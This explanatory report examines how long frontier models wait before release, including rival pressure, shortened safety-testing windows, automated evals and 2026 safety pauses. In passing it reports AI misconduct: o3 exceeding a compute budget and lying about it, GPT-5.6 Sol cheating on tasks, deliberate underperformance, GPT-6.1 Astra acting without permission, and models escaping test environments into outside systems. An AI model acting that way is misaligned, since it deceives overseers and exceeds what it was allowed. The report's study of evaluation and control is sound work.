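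Its release dates and scores can also be used to count how long each company led. OpenAI led for 194 days with o1-mini and o1, from September 2024 to late March 2025. It led for another 161 days, from the launch of o3-pro in June 2025 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. The longer stretch was almost 28 weeks, so a company could still stay ahead for as long as GPT-4 had waited for release, if it kept releasing models.

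Leads may have become shorter for reasons other than competition. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that the chart can be read as evidence of fiercer competition or as a sign that GPT-4 was an outlier. Progress also sped up, with the top score rising by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to a separate Epoch AI analysis. A new model four points ahead of the rest would keep its lead for six months at the slower rate and a little over three at the faster one, even with the same number of competitors.

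### Did a rival move any launch dates?

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. On 27 January, Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive for its price, that OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models" and that "we will pull up some releases" (bring them forward). The Hill quoted the post that week. The post is unusually direct evidence because the head of a closed lab said publicly that a rival had changed his release plans.

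Altman did not say which releases he meant. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* guessed at o3, which OpenAI had already demonstrated. Three OpenAI models came out in the following months:

- o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, launched on 31 January, four days after the post. It must have been nearly ready when Altman wrote, so he can't have saved more than a few days of work on it.
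- GPT-4.5 launched on 27 February, a month after the post. The press had earlier reported a December target, so it was late by that standard.
- o3 launched on 16 April, 79 days after the post and in a different version from the one OpenAI had shown in December.

OpenAI may have brought any of these forward, but outsiders can't tell without its launch plan from before 27 January. Altman also had a reason to make the promise whether or not he could keep it, because he was responding to heavy publicity for a competitor.

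The timing of GPT-5.2 may also reflect a hurried response to a rival, but it could be chance. OpenAI released the model on 11 December 2025, four weeks after GPT-5.1 and 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro had taken the top spot. It beat Google's model by about a third of a point. By Segreto's count, OpenAI released a flagship every 52 days on average in 2025. If those releases were evenly spaced, one would come within 23 days after any given rival launch 44% of the time.

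For GPT-5.5, the evidence is a journalist's interpretation. Goldman wrote that its quick arrival after GPT-5.4 showed how fiercely the labs were competing for business customers, and that OpenAI was trying to counter a belief that it had fallen behind Anthropic in that market. (She put the gap at six weeks, but Epoch dates GPT-5.4 to 5 March, so it was seven.) One business customer, the Bank of New York, had been testing GPT-5.5 for weeks and also had early access to models from Anthropic and other rivals. Large customers can therefore compare models before the public sees them, which puts pressure on a lab well before launch. None of this shows that OpenAI had originally planned a later release.

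Labs also set launch dates for reasons other than competition, such as events and marketing. OpenAI reportedly compressed GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a launch date, but that date may not have been a response to a rival.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI made its safety rules depend partly on what competitors do. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the new version, says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". The clause covers systems at the framework's High threshold or the more serious Critical one, which is for abilities that create an entirely new route to severe harm. OpenAI reasons that such a release would increase the danger whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm.

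OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then lower the safeguards it requires for that type of ability, but only under three conditions:

- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It says publicly that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

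The clause could shorten the wait for a model with High capability only if unfinished safeguards were all that held it back. Such a model cannot launch until its safeguards are good enough, so a lower requirement would let OpenAI launch it sooner. But the clause does not let OpenAI skip or shorten the tests for dangerous abilities, and it doesn't apply when a rival with good safeguards launches first. It is therefore weak evidence that competition had reduced testing, although The Decoder noted that the framework came out shortly after reports of much shorter safety reviews.

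The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful lab. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, and two careful labs with the same clause each require an eight. If a third lab releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score three, both careful labs could go down to four. If the third lab then drops to one, they could go down to two. Only the condition about overall risk would stop them, and each lab judges for itself whether it meets that condition.

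Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions through its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders. When the group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk already present from other developers' models. The three conditions don't apply to this step, so a rival's release could change the outcome without the public acknowledgement the clause requires.

The clause may not last, because OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by 1 September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was still applying the framework on that date, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the Critical threshold for the first time, in cybersecurity.

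### Why a lab might wait anyway

A lab with strong rivals can still have commercial reasons to hold a model back, such as OpenAI's shortage of chips in late 2024 or the reportedly poor return on the cost of Claude 3.5 Opus.

Fear of copying seems to affect what a lab releases more than when. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier given this fear as a reason for not releasing open models, because Chinese firms would use them to improve their own. But rivals can also copy a closed model by distillation, training another model on its answers, and OpenAI was investigating whether DeepSeek had done this. "People will distill our models," Altman said, according to The Hill. "Whatever, that's fine." Competition could still lengthen the wait for the strongest models if labs keep them from rivals, as many of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected.

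GPT-4.5 is the clearest case of a long wait in a crowded market, since DeepSeek released R1 and xAI released Grok 3 before OpenAI launched GPT-4.5. The delay mattered less to OpenAI, however, because o1-mini and o1 kept it at the top of Epoch's index for 194 days, and GPT-4.5's whole wait fell within that period.

OpenAI also slowed down in September 2026, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published that November, Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". They wanted shared safety standards so that careful labs would not be at a disadvantage. They had an interest in stressing this, because such standards would bind their rivals too. Still, OpenAI paused even though it had many rivals at the time.

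### Motive and means

Competition can explain why a lab would want to launch sooner, but that desire alone does not speed up training or testing. To shorten the wait, the lab has to remove idle time, do the work faster, do more of it before pretraining ends, leave some of it until after launch, or skip it.

GPT-4's case suggests that the first of these could save little time. If rivals had pushed OpenAI to launch on the day the Bing preview opened, the wait would have been only about five weeks shorter. GPT-4 would still have waited at least 160 days, while GPT-5.5 probably waited 90 at most. Something other than impatience, such as more chips, earlier preparation or less testing, has to account for the remaining difference of at least ten weeks. GPT-4's wait may also have included earlier slack that outsiders can't see, which would make the unexplained part smaller.

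Competition may still have led to those other changes, since a lab that fears its rivals has more reason to build automatic graders, buy chips and prepare its post-training early. If so, faster post-training is partly a result of competition, and dividing the saved weeks between the two would make little sense.

A narrower question can be tested, which is whether a rival's release makes a lab launch a particular model sooner. Comparing different labs in the same month doesn't answer it, because the labs and their models differ too, as Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 did. Comparing models from one lab is better, but OpenAI's two dated examples don't help much. OpenAI already had the top model on Epoch's index when it launched GPT-5.5, as it did throughout GPT-4.5's wait, yet GPT-5.5's wait was probably less than two-thirds as long. Losing the lead on this measure therefore can't explain the shorter wait.

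A rival's surprise release would be a better test if outsiders could see the lab's launch plan from just before it. Suppose a lab plans to launch a model on 1 June, a rival unexpectedly releases a strong one on 5 May, and the lab launches on 20 May, 12 days early. If the lab's launches normally slip by ten days, the rival's release moved the date by about 22 days. Repeating the comparison over several launches would show whether the effect was real, and the dates on which testers gained and lost access would show whether the lab cut those 22 days from safety testing. DeepSeek's R1 may have been such a surprise for OpenAI, but OpenAI has not published the plans that Altman said he was changing.

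## Was pre-release testing cut?

A lab can shorten the wait for a model by testing it less, since most testing happens after pretraining. People who worked on OpenAI's tests told reporters in 2024 and 2025 that the company had done this. Whether they were right depends on what counts as less testing, which can mean a cut in any of four things:

- **Calendar days**, the time testers had the model before its release.
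- **Tester hours**, the amount of work people put in during those days.
- **Range of risks**, the set of dangers the lab tested for.
- **Version tested**, meaning whether testers examined the final checkpoint or an earlier one.

A lab can cut the calendar days it spends on testing while increasing tester hours. Ten people testing a model for 20 days put in as many hours as 40 people testing it for five, but take four times as long. Press reports mostly cover calendar days, and labs rarely publish tester hours.

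### The Financial Times report

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), Investing.com's summary of the report, eight people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess its models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some had less than a week, and quotes one current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

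The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two further complaints from the sources, about the tests themselves. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning versions of its models to find out how much they could help someone misuse biology, which takes custom datasets and outside experts, but the Financial Times reported that it had done so only with older, less capable models. OpenAI had also run safety tests on checkpoints that it then trained further, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

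OpenAI replied that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the models it released, and that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In these accounts, OpenAI doesn't deny that testers had fewer days.

Eight informants are a lot for a story of this kind. But Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and the other summaries all rely on the same article, so their agreement is not further evidence. The weakest part is the comparison with GPT-4, which had six months of testing, according to The Decoder. OpenAI spent those six months aligning GPT-4, and they were not the time testers had with a finished model, so comparing them with a few days with a nearly finished o3 exaggerates the cut. A fair comparison would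 need the dates on which the same team got access to each model, and OpenAI has not published them.

### One week for GPT-4o

In an earlier case, which OpenAI partly confirmed, members of its safety team felt pressure to rush their tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, according to a July 2024 Washington Post story republished by the Sun Journal. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply its new testing rules, and company leaders had already set a May launch date. Three people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

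A representative of the team that ran the tests confirmed that the tests took one week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". OpenAI's spokesperson said the launch had been stressful but the company had not cut corners, and that it would allow more time in future.

The representative also explained how the team fitted the tests into a week. In April he agreed on a fallback plan with OpenAI's leaders, including Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began to rehearse the tests. It also booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so they could start as soon as the model was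 ready.

OpenAI therefore used money and preparation to make up for some of the lost days, which could have kept tester hours close to what a slower schedule would have allowed. But it could not make up for the time needed to think about the results, and the team had to warn OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse them.

General red teaming of the same model took much longer. OpenAI gave a series of GPT-4o snapshots to more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, from early March to late June 2024. A little over 50 outside experts had tested GPT-4. GPT-4o launched on 13 May, so its testers had nine or ten weeks before launch and about six weeks after. OpenAI also held back some of the model's audio and visual features at launch to continue safety work on them.

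OpenAI tested GPT-4o for either one week or about ten weeks before launch, depending on the type of test. The one-week tests were designed to find the most severe dangers. Staff expected GPT-4o to pass them, so the rush probably did not lead OpenAI to release a dangerous model, but OpenAI should have used the results to set the launch date instead of fitting the tests into the time available.

### How long outside testers had

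Outside groups sometimes publish the dates of their testing. miclchen collected these public statements with an AI model's help and spot-checked them for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR has the longest series of published dates. It grew out of the team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that tested GPT-4. Nobody has published how many days that test lasted.

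| Model | Release | METR's testing window | Days from METR's first access to release | Source for the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 6 days (3 to 9 September) | 9 | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 7 days | unknown | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | mostly one week | unknown | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's | unknown | OpenAI, miclchen |
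| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | three weeks | 28 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 10 days (4 to 14 November) | 15 | METR |

METR had more than three times as long to test GPT-5 as o1-preview, and at least twice as long to test o3 as GPT-4.5. Yet shortly before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days.

The Financial Times could still be right. Its sources were comparing 2025 with GPT-4, and METR's series starts only in September 2024. If outside testers went from months with GPT-4 to under a week with o1-preview, then three weeks with GPT-5 is a partial recovery. The sources also spoke about OpenAI's own staff and several outside groups, while METR's dates cover only METR. Together, the two accounts suggest that some testers at OpenAI had much less time in 2024 and early 2025 than with GPT-4, but not that testing windows kept shrinking through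 2025.

The UK's AI Security Institute had less time with Anthropic's models than METR usually had with OpenAI's. It got an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before launch. It had eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6, according to miclchen. The US government's testing centre had about a week with each of the two Opus models.

Opus 4.6 is also the clearest case of a short testing period limiting what a tester could conclude. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, with the launch planned for 5 February. Apollo expected to need significant time to develop suitable experiments, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the system card and launched the model on schedule.

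SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, two to three weeks before its launch. This testing and Nvidia's early use of the model both suggest that pretraining ended some time before the press reported it.

Google has published less. Its technical report gives only "a number of weeks" as the time outside groups had access to Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 but did not publish its model card, the equivalent of a system card, until some weeks later. The delay does not prove that testing was late, because a lab can finish testing before release and write up the results afterwards. But until the card was published, customers were using a model whose safety results outsiders could not read.

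The European code of practice says that access windows of at least 20 business days are appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. The AEF-1 standard for outside evaluations, to which METR's staff contributed, has a similar figure for substantially new systems. Of the windows in the table, only GPT-5's could have been that long. There were exactly 20 working days between METR's first access on 10 July and the launch, but METR's evaluation took about three weeks, and it isn't clear whether its access continued until release day. The windows in the table may not be typical, since most labs don't publish theirs.

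### What happens inside a window

METR's diary of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, shows how little a count of days can reveal about the amount of testing:

| Date in November 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 | METR gets an early checkpoint |
| 5 | METR gets access to the model's written reasoning and sends OpenAI a list of questions |
| 7 | OpenAI supplies another checkpoint |
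| 10 | OpenAI answers the most important questions |
| 11 | OpenAI tells METR that the checkpoint from the 7th is the final one |
| 12 | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests |
| 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |

METR collected all its published results after the warning on 12 November, except those it labels as coming from an early checkpoint. It then had two days before it sent the draft and at most a week before the model and the final report came out on 19 November. METR fairly describes the whole evaluation as taking place "over two weeks", but it had much less time to produce usable results.

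METR did a lot in that time. It ran the model on 170 tasks and estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and 40 minutes. The margin of error runs from 75 minutes to almost six hours. METR could not finish a like-for-like comparison with OpenAI's own Codex software, and it examined the model's reasoning in only 81 transcripts. It wrote that it hoped to examine the reasoning in all its main runs in future.

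METR also depended on statements from OpenAI. For example, OpenAI said it had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically, and that it had not trained the model to hide its reasoning. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. Relying on such statements saves time because the tester has fewer possibilities to rule out, but it makes the result depend partly on the honesty and knowledge of the company whose model is being tested.

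METR concluded that the model posed little risk of taking over AI research or of escaping human control and surviving on its own. The short window does not make that conclusion unreasonable, because the model was only slightly better than GPT-5, which METR had examined for three weeks. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the GPT-5 evaluation as a big step forward because it introduced the list of questions and used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. METR therefore learned more from its 2025 evaluations than their length suggests.

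### Can automation save the days?

OpenAI's defence is that much of the testing is now automated. Its *Preparedness Framework* relies on automated tests that the company can run often, with human experts checking the results in occasional "deep dives". A lab can run automated tests on every promising checkpoint and have most of the results before the final checkpoint exists.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes large tests that a lab with enough chips can run all at once. To measure hacking ability, OpenAI gave the model more than 100 security puzzles and let it try each one 16 times. The model had to find a hidden piece of text, so a program could check each answer. To measure manipulation, OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations in which GPT-4.5 played a con artist and tried to get money out of GPT-4o.

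Labs can also reuse the human results from these tests, which are slow to collect. OpenAI asked 19 scientists with doctorates questions about faulty laboratory protocols to compare their answers with the model's. It doesn't need to collect the scientists' answers again for the next model. Some of the fall in testing time after GPT-4 could therefore come from reusing earlier work.

METR saves time in a similar way. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 test runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The monitor flagged 27 runs, so staff had to review only 7% of the total, and they found 14 real cases. In an earlier test, the same monitor had caught 95% of known cheating.

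But adding chips can't speed up some tests. In MLE-bench, a set of 75 data science competitions that OpenAI uses to test its models, the model gets 24 hours per competition, and up to 100 in some experiments. A lab can run all 75 at the same time, but a 100-hour attempt still takes more than four days. The minimum testing time grows as models become able to work on longer tasks, and it is longer still if testers need the result of one long run before they design the next.

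Finding a model's full abilities also takes trial and error. OpenAI wrote that its GPT-4.5 results "likely represent lower bounds", because better tools or better ways of drawing out the model's abilities could raise its scores substantially. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of hacking puzzles on the first day, 25% after testers spend a week improving its tools, and 40% after they fine-tune it for another two weeks. A team that stops after the first day reports 10%, and repeating the same test won't correct the figure. This is why the missing fine-tuning tests that the Financial Times described matter.

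Automated monitors also miss problems. METR's monitor caught 79% of examples in which researchers had made a model's reasoning show that it was deliberately underperforming. A program also cannot find a fault that nobody wrote a test for, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed.

Automation is therefore a good reason to spend fewer days repeating known tests, especially for an update to a model that testers already understand. It's a weaker reason to cut testing time for a model like o3, whose new abilities testers still had to discover. OpenAI could strengthen its case by publishing how many hours its staff spent testing each model, or by showing that its automated tests would have found what human testers found in earlier models.

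### Did the tests cover fewer risks?

In April 2025, OpenAI said it would stop assessing new models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune (*OpenAI updated its safety framework*). They gave election interference and propaganda as examples of possible harms.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, was the company's best model on several of these tests. In the con artist game, it got GPT-4o to make a payment in 57% of conversations. In another test, it tricked GPT-4o into saying a secret word 72% of the time, compared with 24% for OpenAI's deep research tool. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5's persuasion risk as medium.

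OpenAI had already written in the GPT-4.5 card that it was reconsidering its approach to these tests, because real influence campaigns depend on how people personalise messages, spread them at scale and present them over time. A simulated conversation between two models leaves all of that out. This is a good argument for watching how people use a model after its release, but a weaker one for dropping the tests, since even poor tests may give some useful warning.

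The change probably didn't save much time, because these tests were already automated. It is evidence that OpenAI narrowed its testing, but not that OpenAI had to do so to launch sooner.

In other areas, the range of testing grew. For o3, OpenAI gave early access to METR, Apollo Research, the security firm Pattern Labs, and the American and British government institutes, which between them tested the model for hacking, dangerous biology, deception and the ability to act on its own. In 2022 and 2023, ARC's test had been the only outside examination of whether GPT-4 could act on its own. Apollo found that o3 sometimes deceived the people it worked for. In one test, the model was told not to change its budget of 100 computing credits. It raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original budget. A lab that tested only for the three kinds of dangerous ability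 in OpenAI's framework might have missed this.

### Which version did the testers see?

METR's access to the final versions of OpenAI's models improved. ARC never had the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released. METR tested earlier checkpoints of GPT-4.5 and o3, although outside assessors also got o3's launch candidates. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR ran most of its tests on the final checkpoint. METR (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked the usual safeguards. METR did not publish how long it had them.

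The sooner a lab releases a model after saving its final checkpoint, the less time anyone has to test that checkpoint before launch. If a lab saves it eight days before launch, it can offer testers eight days with the final checkpoint or a longer period with older ones. Shortening the interval makes this choice harder, even for labs that don't mean to cut testing.

We can estimate from METR's diary how much time the short window saved. OpenAI had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 7 November, at least 12 days before release, unless fixing the bug changed the model. This is one of the few public dates for a final checkpoint at a closed lab. Giving METR that checkpoint for the 20 business days in the European code would have delayed the launch by a little over two weeks, from 19 November to early December.

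A saving of that size matters to a lab that releases a model every few weeks, but it's small next to the drop in waiting time since GPT-4. GPT-5.5 probably reached the public at least 105 days sooner after pretraining than GPT-4 did. Shorter windows at the end could account for perhaps two or three weeks of that. Testing cuts could explain more only if OpenAI also cut the repeated rounds of attack and retraining that took up much of GPT-4's wait, and no public record shows how many rounds later models went through.

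### Testing companies instead of releases

METR's biggest problem in testing GPT-5.6 Sol was cheating, which more days of testing would not have solved. The model cheated on tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, or over 270 hours if it counted as success, and trusted neither number. It also wrote that traditional pre-release tests cannot answer the important question of whether a model is learning to hide bad behaviour from the company's monitoring, because that takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

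METR had been planning a different approach since the autumn of 2025. Its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) proposed assessing each AI company as a whole at regular intervals and combining the results into a public report on the industry. METR ran the first trial from 16 February to 16 March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, along with private information about how staff used and monitored the models.

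METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents probably could not have kept it going against serious efforts to stop it.

METR had more freedom in the trial than in its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI had the right to approve the published report. No company could veto the trial's industry-wide report, but each could ask METR to remove details, and could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information. METR also acknowledged that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not central to its findings, partly because it needs good relations with the companies.

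If this approach spreads, the number of days testers get before a launch will become a worse measure of how closely anyone has examined a model. A lab could shorten its testing windows while outsiders learn more about its systems overall. It could also cite a months-old review to justify giving testers little time with a new model, even though the review would not cover later changes.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the group's evaluation reports by date. It shows none produced with a developer between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, though OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in that period. The first company-wide trial took place during this gap. The list also includes a second company-wide exercise, from August to October 2026, but METR still tests individual models. Its report on Claude Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September,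 the day Anthropic launched the model.

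## Did the wait lengthen again in 2026?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they were holding back models or training runs for safety reasons. Some launches slipped, and one model was left without a launch date. It is harder to say whether the wait from the end of pretraining to release also grew, because neither company has published when pretraining ended for any of the models involved. Anthropic's best-known delay came before pretraining began, so it can't affect that wait.

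### Two staged releases

Anthropic let its staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely from 24 February 2026 and gave it to selected partners 36 to 65 days later. No earlier model has a comparable public date for first staff use, so outsiders can't tell whether this was a long wait.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities, so the wait has no end date. More post-training alone would not necessarily have changed that decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had updated its Mythos models by late November. The Preview itself may therefore never go on general sale.

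OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners on 26 June and to everyone else on 9 July. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) reported on 26 June that the Trump administration, citing security concerns, had asked the company to stagger the release and give customers access one at a time. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched the model to everyone that day, the request delayed the general release by 13 days. But OpenAI had staged earlier releases, including GPT-4's, without a government request, so it may have planned a preview anyway.

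The date of GPT-5.6 Sol's final checkpoint is also partly known. METR tested that checkpoint in June, so OpenAI had saved it at least nine days before general release.

### When did Astra finish training?

GPT-6 Astra is the most important case because it was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have reached that level and confirmed the rating on 1 September. In announcing the decision, it said it believed that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rollout began on 3 September.

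The rollout came 27 days after the first warning. The warning marks a test result, not the end of any stage of training, so the 27 days aren't a pre-release interval. The warning does show that by 7 August OpenAI had a version of Astra good enough to test for hacking.

The date Astra finished pretraining must be inferred. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's "latest models intended for deployment". If the pause was over by then, it had started by 4 August. Astra was probably among those models, and reinforcement learning follows pretraining, so Astra had probably finished pretraining at least 30 days before its rollout.

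Thirty days is also the shortest possible wait for GPT-5.5. Both figures are lower limits, so they can't show which model waited longer. Astra might have finished pretraining in July or in the spring.

Astra's final checkpoint is just as hard to date. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that "some Astra training and evaluations" met its new security rules, which suggests training was still going on. If that training was for the version released in September, the final checkpoint was at most 16 days old at launch. But OpenAI also wrote of "Astra models" in the plural, and it may already have been training the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

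The pause may have delayed the launch by two weeks or much less. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, and it would have needed stronger safeguards for a model with Astra's abilities anyway. If that work was going to take until the end of August, resuming reinforcement learning earlier would not have brought the launch forward.

### The October release that didn't happen

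OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October, four to eight weeks after it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. That was about the same pace as its releases earlier in the year, so the company was not planning to release its strongest models more slowly. On 28 September it announced that it was holding GPT-6.1 Astra back.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, wrote that it did worse than earlier models on tests of both. In testing, it sometimes continued a task without the user's permission and tried to use outside tools or services even when this might be unsafe.

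The fault is hard to fix because of a trade-off Jain described between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, and training it to stop more often could undo an improvement OpenAI wanted.

The timing made a quick fix even less likely. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training had reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network controls, so the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. If the halt covered GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI could not respond to the bad results by retraining and retesting the model, as it had with GPT-4. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* quoted the company's promise to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

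Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra or delayed it. Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, called it a delay, while 吕 wrote that OpenAI had given up on the October release. Both can be right, since OpenAI dropped the October date without announcing a new one. If the model never comes out, it will have no interval between training and release, like Claude 3.5 Opus.

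The table sets out what the public dates support for each of the four models.

| Model | Days since pretraining ended | Days since staff began wide use | Days since the first outside tester got access | Days since final checkpoint | Counted to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | unknown | 36 to 65 | unknown | unknown | selected partners, April |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | unknown | unknown | at least 9 | at least 9 | general release, 9 July |
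| GPT-6 Astra | probably at least 30 | unknown | unknown | unknown, perhaps 16 at most | start of rollout, 3 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | no interval | no interval | no interval | no interval | not released |

### How OpenAI's new rules add time

OpenAI said it slowed down in August because of Astra's possible rating and the July incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running on research clusters in any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could restart. On 18 August it still had a significant number of Astra jobs on hold, along with its largest planned reinforcement-learning run.

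These delays were temporary, but OpenAI also made a lasting change. It now requires automatic monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored, though the figure varies a lot.

Suppose a reinforcement-learning run would normally take ten weeks, and generating the model's answers accounts for 80% of its computing. If monitoring all of those answers takes 20% as much computing as generating them, it adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% to the total. Without extra chips, the run would take 11.6 weeks, about 11 days longer. The September halt was the same length, but monitoring would delay every run. A lab with spare chips could avoid the delay by paying for the extra computing.

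Alerts can also cause delays. When the system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. How much this slows training depends on the number of false alarms, which the company hasn't published.

In late September, OpenAI went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be "safety cases", evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents this as a long-term goal, not a standard the company already meets.

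OpenAI described the resulting system on 18 November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The most detailed outside account is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. A model now goes through three stages, and OpenAI must complete a safety review of the model and its safeguards before moving it to the next one:

1. In the research stage, staff train, test and use the model inside an isolated environment with no internet connection.
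2. In internal deployment, employees use it for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.
3. In external deployment, OpenAI offers it to customers.

Before the second stage, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security limits, partly by replaying records of past coding work. Before the third, it runs more safety tests and reviews the alerts the model set off while staff used it. It also brings in outside testers for its most capable models. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or decide not to release the model.

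This arrangement could lengthen the wait even if no task takes longer than before, because it limits how much work can overlap. Suppose post-training takes six weeks, and a staff trial and outside testing take three weeks each. If staff and testers both work with nearly finished checkpoints during the last three weeks of post-training, the model is ready six weeks after pretraining ends. If each step waits for the previous one, the model is ready after 12 weeks. The actual effect is probably somewhere in between, since OpenAI can still test a model while training it, and outside testers could work during the staff trial.

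OpenAI wrote in its November post that these measures slow its releases but make it more confident that it is proceeding safely, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post. The admission is believable, because the steps clearly take time and a company that makes money by selling new models has little reason to invent a delay. But OpenAI also had a reason to look cautious while its models' escapes were in the news, and these accounts of the post don't give the length of the delay.

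### What did Anthropic delay?

On 30 November, Amodei announced a six-week delay to the training schedule, which some news reports described as a delay to a release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model and would use the six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Mathur's headline, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, gives the same impression, but the article correctly describes a change to the training schedule.

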